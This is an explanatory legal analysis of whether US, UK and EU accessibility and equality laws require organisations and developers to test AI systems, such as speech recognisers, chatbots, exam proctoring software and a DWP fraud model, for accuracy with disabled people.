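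In *Enyart v. National Conference of Bar Examiners* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld orders allowing Stephanie Enyart, a law graduate with severe sight loss, to take the bar exam on a laptop with software that magnified the text and read it aloud. The examiners had offered alternatives including a human reader, enlarged print and a video magnifier, but the court rejected their argument that they only had to provide reasonable access. There was evidence that the magnifier would make Enyart ill and that she could not follow complex legal questions by ear alone. The court considered what worked for her, so it did not matter that the examiners' options worked for other blind candidates.

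Many exam boards now use proctoring software that monitors candidates through a webcam and flags behaviour such as looking away or talking. A candidate with low vision may lean so close to the screen that her face leaves the frame, and a candidate who dictates answers will talk throughout. The score is probably still accurate if a reviewer checks the recording and clears it, but if the software ends the session or the board cancels the result, the candidate has no score that reflects her ability. A candidate who knows that the software tracks her eyes may also force herself to sit still, and so read more slowly and lose marks without triggering a flag, in which case the board's records would not show the harm.

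Extra time can make a candidate more likely to be wrongly investigated. Suppose the software wrongly flags a candidate once an hour on average, and the board investigates anyone with more than four flags. In a three-hour exam, most candidates would stay under the limit. A candidate with double time would collect about six flags and be investigated because of her accommodation.

Section 36.309 helps some of these candidates more than others, because its accuracy rule mentions only sensory, manual and speaking skills. An autistic candidate who looks away from the screen to think would have to rely on the ADA's broader requirement that such exams be accessible to disabled people. These candidates could ask for a human proctor, and a board that agreed would probably meet its obligations without testing the software. But a candidate who does not know what triggers a flag has no reason to ask.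 A board that has never measured how often its software flags people who use magnifiers would also struggle to show that it chose the method that "best" ensures an accurate result.

### Why the method stays open

Each of these rules requires an accurate result or an accessible service, and mostly leaves the public body, hospital or exam board to decide how to achieve it. This makes sense because a small town may get better results from having a person answer the telephone than from paying to test its speech recogniser, and a particular piece of software matters more to someone like Enyart than how well software works on average.

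The drawback is that the body can also choose not to check whether its system fails disabled people. The Los Angeles library waited for complaints and Idaho stopped testing. In both cases, disabled people had to litigate for years before a judge ordered regular checks.

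## Do accessibility standards require testing with disabled people?

US accessibility standards mostly list features that a product must have, and a company can check for nearly all of them without involving a disabled person. The telecommunications rules go further by requiring companies to evaluate accessibility while they design a phone or a calling service. Companies must also consider including disabled people in their tests, but each company decides whether to include them.

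### What a WCAG check covers

WCAG 2.1, published in 2018, has 50 criteria at the two levels that US regulators use, A and AA. Each is a statement that a tester can judge true or false. The contrast criterion requires ordinary text to have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background, which software can measure. The keyboard criterion requires that users be able to do everything without a mouse, with narrow exceptions such as freehand drawing. A sighted tester can check this by unplugging the mouse. Another criterion requires a site that automatically detects an input error to identify the error and describe it in text.

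Suppose a city adds a chatbot to its housing page. The text is black on white, residents can reach the message box with the Tab key, and a screen reader announces each reply. A man with aphasia who has lost his job types "rent no pay job gone", and the chatbot replies with instructions for paying rent online. It has misinterpreted his message, but it meets all three criteria. The rule on mistakes doesn't help him because it applies only to errors that the software detects, and it detected none here.

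W3C, which publishes WCAG, warns in its guidance that content can meet every criterion and still be unusable for some disabled people. It recommends including disabled people in testing, but a site can conform to WCAG without doing so.

Captions are a partial exception. WCAG requires them on live and recorded video, and if a speech recogniser writes them, its output is the accessibility feature. A deaf viewer who gets the wrong words does not have access to the speech. W3C says automatic captions are not enough unless someone has confirmed they are accurate, but WCAG sets no maximum error rate.

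### The web rules and their delay

In April 2024 the Justice Department made WCAG 2.1 AA the standard for state and local government websites and apps under Title II of the ADA. The rule covers content that a government provides through contractors or licences, so a city would be responsible for a chatbot it bought, but the developer has no duty under the rule.

Governments serving 50,000 people or more were originally due to comply by 24 April 2026. Four days before that date, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the deadline to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special districts, which run single services such as water supply, now have until 26 April 2028.

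The Department gave several reasons. Schools, colleges and small governments had complained that they lacked the money and staff. The Department had expected technology to make the work easier, but concluded that generative AI cannot yet reliably repair inaccessible documents in large numbers. The Department also feared a wave of lawsuits against governments that were not ready, because individuals can sue under Title II. It added that governments are now using generative AI to produce much new content that may be inaccessible.

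The evidence on cost was mixed. The Small Business Administration's advocacy office believed that the Department of Justice had underestimated the burden on small governments. But the National Association of Counties, which also wanted more time, surveyed its members and concluded from 18 replies that the Department's estimates were accurate or too high, although the costs still exceeded what counties had budgeted. The Department estimated that the delay would save $2.775 billion over ten years, but it could not quantify the benefits that disabled people would lose in the meantime.

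The Department's weakest argument was that WCAG links to explanatory pages that W3C can change at any time, leaving governments unsure what the law requires. But the rule adopted the fixed 2018 text, and W3C treats the linked pages as explanation, not as requirements. A year's delay also does not change the links.

The Department is considering changes to the substance of the rule, but if it proposes none and nothing else justifies a further delay, it expects to enforce the rule on the new dates. The general duty to make online services accessible applies in the meantime. Sims (2026) still treated the new deadline as firm in November 2026, warning in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* that the extension, which had looked like a respite, now left little time.

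The federal Department of Health and Human Services has also delayed the deadlines for its parallel rule under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act. The rule applies WCAG 2.1 AA to organisations that receive the department's money, including hospitals and clinics. *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), published in May, extended the deadline to 11 May 2027 for recipients with 15 or more employees and to 10 May 2028 for smaller ones. A mental health company had told the government that the standards brought no "material benefits", but the department replied that a patient who cannot use a clinic's website or app is denied health care.

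Neither rule requires testing with disabled people, but the Title II rule gives governments one reason to do it. A site that falls short of WCAG still complies if the government can show that the shortfall barely affects disabled people, who must be able to use the content about as quickly, privately, independently and easily as others. Trials with disabled residents would be good evidence of that. But a government whose chatbot meets every WCAG criterion doesn't need this defence, so it doesn't have this reason to test.

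### What federal agencies must buy

The Section 508 standards, which cover federal agencies' own technology, use an older version of WCAG and add nine functional performance criteria. These criteria apply where the technical rules do not address something a product does. Each describes a type of user, such as someone without vision, without hearing or with limited reach and strength.

Two of the nine criteria matter most for AI. One requires products that use speech for input or control to offer at least one way to operate them without speech. A telephone system with a keypad option would probably pass, however badly it understood slurred speech. None of the criteria covers people who can speak but whom software often misunderstands. The other criterion requires features that make a product "simpler and easier" to use for people with limited cognitive, language and learning abilities. The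 man with aphasia could argue that a chatbot that cannot understand him is not simple to use. But the standards do not define how simple a product must be, so an agency could argue that plain wording and large buttons are enough.

The standards also require agencies to identify the needs of disabled users and work out how those users will perform the product's functions. An agency that took this requirement seriously would consult some disabled users, but the standards leave the method to the agency.

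In practice, agencies rely heavily on their suppliers' conformance reports. A supplier usually fills in a template from an industry association, marking each criterion as "supports", "partially supports" or "does not support", and describes how it evaluated the product. The supplier can do this itself, without disabled testers. A company selling a speech recogniser could truthfully write "supports" on every line without measuring its word error rate for anyone with dysarthria.

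Federal agencies do even this level of checking inconsistently. According to the GAO's *Federal Accessibility*, a November 2026 report by Congress's audit office, agencies should test technology for accessibility before deploying it under government-wide guidance, but most that answered a federal survey in 2025 reported inconsistent testing. Of three departments the GAO examined closely, Homeland Security generally followed good practice. Agriculture had an outdated policy and no manual. Housing and Urban Development had paused some of the work, including verifying test results, because of staffing. The auditors also anonymously reported accessibility problems to 23 agencies, and 14 fixed them.

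### The telecommunications rules

Section 255 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, requires telephone services and equipment to be accessible to disabled people. The Communications and Video Accessibility Act of 2010 extended similar duties to newer services such as text messaging and video calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces both laws, and its rules come closer than any other US accessibility standard to requiring companies to test before release.

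FindLaw's *Product design, development, and evaluation* reproduces the main provision, section 6.7 of the FCC's rules. Manufacturers and service providers "shall evaluate" the accessibility, usability and compatibility of their products throughout design and development, "as early and consistently as possible", and must identify barriers. Section 7.7 imposes the same duty for voicemail and telephone menus.

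The second half of section 6.7, on disabled people, is much less strict. Companies "shall consider" four factors "as the manufacturer deems appropriate": including disabled people in market research, including them in product trials and testing, working with disability organisations, and making reasonable efforts to validate unproven access solutions with disabled people or with expert disability organisations. A company would break the rule if it never considered including disabled people, but probably not if it considered doing so and decided against it.

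Section 14.20, which covers the services added in 2010, requires companies to identify barriers but does not mention testing with disabled people. The table shows what each rule requires and what it leaves open.

| FCC rule | The company must | The company may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 6.7 and 7.7: telephone services and equipment, voicemail, telephone menus | Evaluate accessibility throughout design, identify barriers, consider the four factors | Whether to involve disabled people, and how |
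| Section 14.20(b): messaging, video calls, other internet calls | Consider the FCC's performance objectives early, implement them where achievable, identify barriers | How to look for barriers |
| Section 14.31: all of the above | Keep records of its accessibility work and certify every year that it has done so | What format to keep them in |

The mandatory duty to identify barriers still gives companies some reason to do the discretionary testing. In the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Tentative Findings* (2026), the advocacy group Disability Belongs argues that testers who do not use a product the way disabled people use it may miss barriers. If so, a company that tests only with its own engineers may miss barriers it has a duty to identify. The fourth factor, on validating unproven solutions, also suits AI features. Automatic captions may work badly for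 some speakers, so a company that offers them as its solution for deaf users would need a good reason for not testing them with those users.

The records make the duty easier to enforce. They must cover the company's efforts to consult disabled people, its products' accessibility features, and the products' compatibility with assistive equipment. If a customer makes an informal complaint, the company must produce documents showing its "due diligence" at the design, development, testing and deployment stages. Because the FCC requires telephone companies to keep these records, a company could hardly withhold them as legal advice, as Workday did with its bias tests. But the customer receives only a non-confidential summary of the company's answer, so detailed test results may never become public.

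### How much a company must fix

A company that finds a barrier does not always have to remove it. Under section 255, it must make its product accessible if this is "readily achievable", which means that the company can do it easily and without much difficulty or expense. The 2010 Act is stricter. It requires accessibility unless this is not "achievable", defined as "with reasonable effort or expense". According to the FCC's *Implementing the Provisions of the Communications Act of 1934* (2011), the order that put the Act into effect, the answer depends on four things:

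- the nature and cost of the steps needed
- their technical and economic impact on the company and the product
- the type of business the company runs
- whether the company offers other accessible products with a range of features and prices.

A company that relies on this defence has to prove it.

These limits apply to fixing barriers. The duties to evaluate in section 6.7 and to identify barriers in section 14.20 have no cost exception, so a small manufacturer that could not afford to redesign its phone would still have to find out who could not use it.

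A large video-call company's captions might get half the words wrong for people with severe dysarthria. Fine-tuning the speech recogniser on existing recordings of dysarthric speech would probably reduce the errors with reasonable effort. But the company could reply that the 2010 Act does not require every feature to be accessible for every disability, and that the speaker can type in its text chat.

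### Which AI products the rules cover

Most chatbots fall outside the FCC's rules. The 2010 Act covers "advanced communications services", including electronic messaging, but Congress defined messaging as text sent "between individuals". In 2011 the FCC interpreted this to exclude communications between a person and a machine. If a bank adds an AI assistant to a messaging app, these rules require the app to be accessible for messages between customers, but not for messages between a customer and the assistant. Similarly, the rules cover private messages on social networks but not public posts.

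It is less clear whether the Act covers spoken assistants. The Act separately covers internet voice services, defined as services that enable "real-time voice communications" to or from the user's location. That definition omits the words "between individuals", so a claimant could argue that it covers a spoken conversation with an AI assistant. The FCC might answer that Congress meant calls between people, as the rest of the Act suggests. The 2011 order excluded conversations with machines only in its discussion of text, so the point remains arguable.

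The case for coverage is stronger for telephone menus. The FCC describes interactive voice response systems, which section 7.7 covers, as phone systems that give callers "menus of choices". An American version of Emma, the AI receptionist, would do much the same job by asking callers what they wanted and routing them. However, the FCC's definition ties these menus to operating a telecommunications service, which describes routing a call better than booking an appointment. If the rule did apply, the company providing the system would have to evaluate it throughout design, and failure to understand slurred speech would be an obvious barrier to look for.

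The FCC's rules come closest to regulating model performance in their requirements for video calls. In 2023 the FCC confirmed that the Act covers video conferencing platforms, and in 2024 it added performance objectives for them that include accurate captions synchronised with the speech. It set no maximum error rate, but a company cannot judge whether its captions are accurate without measuring them. The platform is also responsible for the components of its service, so it could not blame a speech recogniser it had bought. The recogniser's developer has no duty of its own under the Act if it only supplies the component.

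The FCC also deals with speech recognition directly in relay services. In IP Relay, one such service, the operator types out the other caller's words for a deaf person to read. In *Internet-Based Telecommunications Relay Service Modernization* (2026), a proposal published in March, the FCC asks whether speech recognition could do the transcription and whether the service needs quality metrics. According to *Updates to Telecommunications Relay Services Accessibility Frameworks Promise Significant Changes*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the FCC already certifies other relay providers whose captions are fully automated. Quality metrics would show the FCC how well the model works, but they would reveal a disparate failure only if the FCC also required separate results for callers with accents or speech impairments.

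### Are the rules still in force, and does the FCC enforce them?

In July 2026, the FCC still treated all three sets of rules as current. In February, the FCC's *Accessibility Recordkeeping Compliance Certification and Contact Information Reporting Requirements* (2026) reminded companies of their duty to keep records and file annual certificates. In April, two senators introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *To update the 21st Century Communications and Video Accessibility Act of 2010* (2026), and the Senate referred it to a committee.

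Enforcement depends almost entirely on complaints, and there are few. A customer must first ask the FCC's disability office to help settle the dispute, and can file an informal complaint if that fails. According to the FCC, consumers made 40 such requests under these laws in 2024 and 2025. The office settled 39 of them through negotiation, but 11 of the 40 took more than 180 days. The other request led to the only informal complaint in those two years, about a phone company that would not send large-print bills to a legally blind customer.

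Many of the other disputes were about login checks that blind or older customers could not complete or phone companies that refused relay calls. These are mostly interface failures that customers notice at once. In its account of the 40 requests, the FCC does not mention anyone challenging how a company had evaluated its product during design. Customers rarely know how a company tested its product, so a system that relies on their complaints will seldom enforce a duty to evaluate.

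The FCC tentatively found that the companies continue to include disabled people in design and development. The American Council of the Blind, an advocacy group, agreed that the major telecommunications companies do a good job of seeking input from blind people. But advocates told the FCC that automated captions can be inaccurate for people with speech disabilities, and that speech recognition may not work reliably for them. In comments on the tentative findings, disability groups asked the FCC to record that barriers persist, including "unique risks and shortcomings" of AI-enabled tools. The FCC had to send its final findings to Congress by 8 October 2026.

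Thirty years after Congress passed section 255, large phone companies seem to consult disabled people fairly commonly, but speech recognition still fails some of the people they consult. The rules require the companies to look for these failures but not to report how large the problem is.

### Settlements that require user tests or accurate captions

Settlements can be more specific than the standards. In March 2014 the tax preparation company H&R Block settled a case brought by the National Federation of the Blind and two blind people, which the Justice Department had joined. Its website and apps did not work properly with assistive technology. Under a five-year consent decree, the company had to meet WCAG 2.0 AA, run regular automated tests, have groups of users test its products, and have an outside consultant evaluate them every year. H&R Block also paid $45,000 to the two individuals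 and a $55,000 civil penalty.

The decree required user testing separately from WCAG conformance, so a company that met every criterion would still have had to watch people use the product. Watching someone try to file a tax return can reveal problems that no criterion describes. The same requirement in a settlement over a chatbot would have a good chance of exposing the misunderstanding on the housing page if the testers included someone with aphasia.

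A year later the Justice Department reached a four-year settlement with edX, an online course platform that Harvard and MIT had founded. EdX agreed to bring its website, apps and course platform up to WCAG 2.0 AA within 18 months, hire a consultant to evaluate them, and ask learners for feedback on accessibility. The settlement bound the company that built the platform rather than the universities that supplied most of its courses. Most laws that apply to AI products instead bind the organisations that use them.

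The National Association of the Deaf sued both Harvard and MIT, alleging that many of their public videos had no captions or captions too inaccurate to follow. Harvard settled in November 2019 and MIT in February 2020. Both agreed to provide captions of industry-standard quality for new public videos and major live-streamed events, and to report every six months on the caption requests they received. The universities could use speech recognition, but in effect had to correct its output wherever it fell below the standard, a requirement that matters most for lecturers with a stammer or dysarthria.

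## What does Britain's equality duty require public bodies to check?

Before adopting a policy, British public bodies must take reasonable steps to find out whether it could put disabled people at a disadvantage. This requirement comes from the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010*. Under most of the American rules, an organisation that never tests its software breaks no law until the software fails somebody. A British public body can break the equality duty by failing to check, even if its software works equally well for everyone.

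### Due regard

Section 149 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to three needs: eliminating discrimination, advancing equality of opportunity, and fostering good relations between different groups. The duty covers eight characteristics, including disability, race and sex. A private company that carries out a public function has the same duty for that function. A GP surgery is therefore probably bound when it treats NHS patients, even though its partners own the business.

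Advancing equality for disabled people includes steps "to take account of disabled persons' disabilities". According to the official notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, an authority may treat disabled people more favourably than others to do this.

The courts worked out much of the meaning of "due regard" in disputes about disability, such as *Bracking* (2013), in which disabled people challenged the closure of a fund that helped them live independently. An authority must consider equality before and during a decision, and keep considering it afterwards. It cannot delegate the duty or treat it as a box-ticking exercise. An authority that lacks relevant information must get it, which often means consulting the people affected.

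Once an authority has properly made these checks, it decides how much weight to give the findings. It could discover that a new telephone system will work worse for people with slurred speech and still install it without breaching section 149. Those callers would have to rely on other parts of the Equality Act, such as the ban on indirect discrimination.

### Facial recognition in Cardiff

The main case on software is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times at public events. Cameras compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people, and an officer checked each possible match before anyone acted on it. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice in Cardiff. He argued, among other things,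 that the force had never properly considered whether the software made more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities.

Bridges did not claim that the software was biased, and there was no evidence that it was, so the lower court thought his argument had "an air of unreality". The Court of Appeal disagreed because the duty is meant to stop an authority from overlooking something it ought to know. The duty "does not require the impossible", but it does require reasonable enquiries into effects the authority does not yet know about.

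The police argued that an officer always checked the match. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, and that checking each match did not show the force whether its software was biased.

The force also relied on figures from one of its officers, who had reviewed 290 alerts. Of the 188 alerts for men, 124 were false (66%), and of the 102 for women, 84 were false (82%). He saw no bias, and pointed out that the software had wrongly matched many of the women to the same two people on the watchlist. The court found the figures inadequate because nobody knew how many men and women had walked past the cameras. If 100,000 men and 10,000 women had done so, for example, a woman would have been almost seven times as likely as a man to trigger a false alert. The force could not work out the real rates because it deleted the data on people who did not match, to protect their privacy. The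 court accepted this, but said the software might still have a built-in bias "which needs to be tested".

The manufacturer had refused to release details of its training data, which it considered commercially sensitive, but said the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. Bridges's expert answered that this was not enough to rule out bias. The court did not decide who was right. It held that the company's secrecy might be understandable but did not excuse the police, who had never satisfied themselves about bias "either directly or by way of independent verification". An American court let Workday keep its bias tests secret as legal advice, but a British authority that cannot see its supplier's results has to get the evidence some other way.

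The lower court had treated the project as a pilot that the force was keeping under review. The Court of Appeal said the duty is the same during a pilot, and that gathering information may matter even more at that stage.

### Why the reasoning extends to disability

The judges discussed only race and sex, but they relied on general principles, and section 149 applies to disability in the same way. The case for requiring checks may even be stronger for speech recognition. In *Bridges*, the court had expert evidence that some facial recognition systems are biased, but none about the system the police used, whereas researchers have found large accuracy gaps in commercial speech recognition services. An NHS surgery that installed a system like Emma without asking how it handles slurred speech would struggle to argue that it had no reason to ask.

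The surgery's lawyers could point out that the court said the duty's requirements depend on context, and that it stressed the history of distrust between the police and ethnic minorities. A booking line is also less intrusive than police surveillance. These arguments might reduce how much the surgery has to do, but they probably would not excuse doing nothing.

No court seems to have applied *Bridges* to an AI system that works badly for disabled people, so it is unsettled how many kinds of impairment an authority must consider and whether a small surgery could rely on its supplier's figures. The phrase "independent verification" in that judgment suggests that a supplier's assurance would not be enough, but a surgery could perhaps rely on an outside laboratory's test that the supplier had paid for. It is also harder to find enough people with each impairment to tell a real difference from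 chance than to find enough men and women.

### Universal Credit advances

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published more about checking an AI system for bias than most authorities have. People who apply for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since May 2022, the DWP has used a machine learning model to pick out requests that may be fraudulent. The DWP says it built the model without any outside company, so no supplier can withhold information from it.

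A DWP employee reviews each request the model flags, without being told that the model flagged it, and decides whether to pay. Genuine claimants whom the model flags typically get their money a day later than others. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, groups the model flags too often are also more likely to have to provide extra evidence.

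DWP analysed the fairness of its AI fraud detection system internally in February 2024, and released the analysis to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, after a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. But DWP had blacked out so much that readers could not tell whether the system was more or less likely to flag disabled people wrongly. DWP said the differences raised no immediate concerns of discrimination, partly because a person makes every decision.

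A fuller assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), followed in July 2025. It covers requests between April 2024 and March 2025 and compares how likely the model was to flag requests from different groups. It also compares how likely a flagged request was to be "correct", meaning that an employee then refused it. In the table, 1.00 means that the two groups had the same likelihood.

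| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of being flagged | Likelihood that a flag was correct | DWP's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

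None of these rows measures disability. DWP collects disability data through optional questions and does not analyse a characteristic if fewer than 70% of people answer. Too few flagged claimants had answered, so age was the only protected characteristic DWP measured. The illness row comes from a different question about "any disabilities, illnesses, or ongoing conditions", and DWP warns that the answers cannot stand in for disability as the Equality Act defines it.

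The illness figures are still the closest evidence on disability, and they are mixed. Suppose the model flagged 100 of every 1,000 people without a reported illness, and employees refused 40 of those people's requests. At DWP's ratios, it would flag 37 of every 1,000 people with a reported illness, and employees would refuse about 8. People with a reported illness would be less likely to be wrongly flagged (29 in 1,000 against 60), but a larger share of the flags against them would be wrong (78% against 60%).

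DWP called the illness result "good" because both ratios were below 1. This is a weak test, since two ratios can be on the same side of 1 even when the model's flags are much less accurate for one group. It also led DWP to the odd conclusion that non-UK nationals needed further action and the illness group did not, even though flags were almost exactly as accurate for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals.

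DWP also counts every refusal as a correct flag. Someone too ill to find the right documents in time might be refused without having lied, and DWP would still count the case as a fraud caught by the model. The published figures do not show how often this happens.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, which it said was about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. But it decided to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

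After the 2024 analysis, Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project accused DWP of a "hurt first, fix later" approach because it had not checked most protected characteristics. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* criticises DWP for going to court to keep details of the model's risks secret. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* says the model discriminated against disabled people, among others. The published figures don't establish this, because DWP hid the direction of the 2024 result and the 2025 figures on illness are mixed.

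The critics' better argument is about what DWP has not measured, including disability. DWP did far more than South Wales Police, and for age it has probably done what *Bridges* requires. But under *Bridges* an authority that lacks relevant information has a duty to get it, so a low response rate does not obviously excuse DWP from measuring disability. DWP could survey a sample of claimants. It could probably also compare people who receive disability benefits with people who don't, although the two groups would not exactly match the legal definition of disability.

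DWP does not seem to have published a new fairness assessment in 2026. In August, the IMA, an official watchdog for EU citizens' rights, still relied on the 2025 assessment when it accepted DWP's safeguards on nationality (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). In October, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. DWP replied that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

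In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model, which selects existing claims for review. DWP again said that staff would make all the decisions. After *Bridges*, the department is not exempt from checking the model for bias against disabled claimants just because staff make the decisions or the model is still being tested.

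### Reasonable adjustments in advance

Private companies do not have the equality duty unless they carry out public functions, but they have to make reasonable adjustments. Section 29 of the Equality Act applies the duty to make adjustments to anyone who provides a service to the public, whether or not they charge for it. Lawyers call this duty anticipatory because it applies before a particular person asks for an adjustment.

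British employers have a narrower duty. They do not have to make an adjustment for a job applicant if they do not know, and could not reasonably be expected to know, that the applicant is disabled and likely to be at a disadvantage. An applicant whose slurred speech lowers her score in an automated video interview may therefore face the same difficulty in Britain as in the United States.

Suppose a bank replaces its telephone menu with a voice assistant that cannot recognise the speech of a customer with dysarthria. She has to show that the assistant put people like her at a substantial disadvantage, which the Act defines as more than minor or trivial, and that it affected her. She need not show that she had told the bank about her speech. The bank is liable if it failed to take a reasonable step that would have avoided the problem.

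This implies that the bank must make some enquiries, because it can't plan for difficulties it doesn't know about. The statutory code of practice tells providers not to wait until a disabled person wants to use the service, though they need not anticipate every individual's needs. But the bank could comply without testing the assistant, for example by letting every caller reach a person quickly. It would have to publicise this option better than the Doncaster surgeries publicised their bypass lists.

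The duty can also bind a developer that sells directly to the public. A company offering a voice assistant to British consumers provides a service even if it has no physical shop, whereas the lack of one may matter in the United States. It is less clear whether the company would have to improve its speech recogniser. A customer could argue that retraining is a reasonable step, since fine-tuning reduces errors on dysarthric speech. The company could reply, as it might under the ADA, that a provider never has to change the fundamental nature of its service. That reply is weak if the service is understanding speech, but British courts do not seem to have considered the question.

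### Enforcement and suppliers

A breach of the equality duty does not by itself entitle anyone to damages, whereas people who are refused a reasonable adjustment can sue the service provider in a county court for damages, including for injury to feelings. Claimants usually challenge a breach of the duty through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, and they generally have to apply within three months. Bridges, who had Liberty's support, won his case but received only a declaration that the force had broken the law. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the regulator, can also investigate an authority and order it to comply.

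A claimant also has to find out that an authority is using AI and has not checked it. DWP publishes a record of its advances model under a government transparency scheme, but it withheld the entries on the model's training data and on how often it uses the model. Section 149 itself does not require authorities to publish test results.

The equality duty affects developers only through their contracts with public bodies. In November 2026 a minister told MPs, in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), that DWP's suppliers must provide "relevant AI and security evidence" when they bid. The question was about cybersecurity, and the minister mentioned security requirements but not accuracy for disabled people. DWP could ask bidders for evidence of that accuracy in the same way. A surgery could ask QuantumLoopAI how often Emma misunderstands slurred speech. If the company refused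 to say, the surgery would have to arrange its own test or consider another supplier.

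## What do the EU AI Act and the European Accessibility Act require developers to test?

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires developers to test certain AI systems before selling them. It puts most of its duties on the company that builds a system, whereas Britain's equality duty falls on the public body that uses one. But the AI Act's testing rules apply only to a list of high-risk uses, do not require tests on disabled people, and do not take effect until December 2027. The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 and covers many everyday products and services, but it mainly concerns interface accessibility.

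### Who must comply, and for which systems

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The provider's location doesn't matter, so an American company that sells hiring software to employers in France has to comply.

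A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes education, employment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control. The list covers software that filters job applications or sorts emergency calls, but not general chatbots or booking lines like Emma.

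A company can become a provider without building an AI system, because the system's use matters. Under Article 25 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*), a business that gives a general AI system a high-risk purpose counts as the provider of the resulting system. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank CVs would probably take on the provider's testing duties.

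*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It requires the chatbot's original developer to help the new provider by telling it about known failures and giving it technical access for testing. But the developer does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to avoid the duty.

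Companies that supply components have a similar duty. If a video interview company buys a speech recogniser, the supplier must agree in writing to provide the information and access the company needs to comply. In the United States, such a supplier would probably not be liable to applicants. The EU rule exempts free, open-source components other than general-purpose models, so a company that builds its product on the open version of Whisper would probably have to do all the testing itself.

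### Risks, data and accuracy

The table shows the main duties for high-risk systems.

| Article | The provider must | Concerns | Names disability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks, and test before sale | Interface and model performance | No, only "vulnerable groups" |
| 10 | Check data for bias and use representative data | Model performance | No |
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it | Model performance | No |
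| 16(l) | Meet EU accessibility requirements | Interface | Only through the laws it cites |
| 43 | Show that the system meets Articles 8 to 15 | Interface and model performance | No |

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must choose metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them before sale. Emergency-call software tested against a single accuracy threshold of 95% could pass while failing every caller with dysarthria, if those callers made fewer than 5% of the calls.

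Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". Disabled people are almost certainly among these groups, because Article 60, on trials in real-world conditions, refers to "vulnerable groups due to their age or disability". Article 60 protects disabled people who take part in a trial but does not require the provider to recruit any.

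The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to check their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must take steps to prevent or reduce any biases they find. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used.

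How much Article 10 requires depends on the system. Slurred speech is a common sign of a stroke, so callers with slurred speech are among the most important users of emergency-call software. Test calls that included none of them would hardly be representative. It is harder to say how many blind or autistic applicants a set of CVs needs, and Article 10 gives no number.

The ban on discrimination is also clearer in some fields than in others. An EU directive from 2000 prohibits disability discrimination in employment, but the EU has no equivalent law for most goods and services. For a credit-scoring system, a regulator would have to rely more on the broader reference to fundamental rights, which include protection from disability discrimination under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

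Article 10 regulates the data, but a model can fail people even when its data represent them. When developers added examples of wheelchair users to the simulations that Jutta Treviranus tested, the vehicle still drove into her friend. So a provider also has to check the system's results.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. One overall figure could satisfy this. But Article 13 requires the instructions to include the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. The documentation must also include the metrics the provider used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". These rules come closest to requiring an evaluation broken down by group,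 but the provider still largely decides which groups to report.

### Accessibility and the conformity check

*Article 16*(l) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to comply with "accessibility requirements in accordance with" two EU directives, the European Accessibility Act and a directive on public bodies' websites and apps. *Recital 80* says providers should build accessibility into the design of their systems as far as possible.

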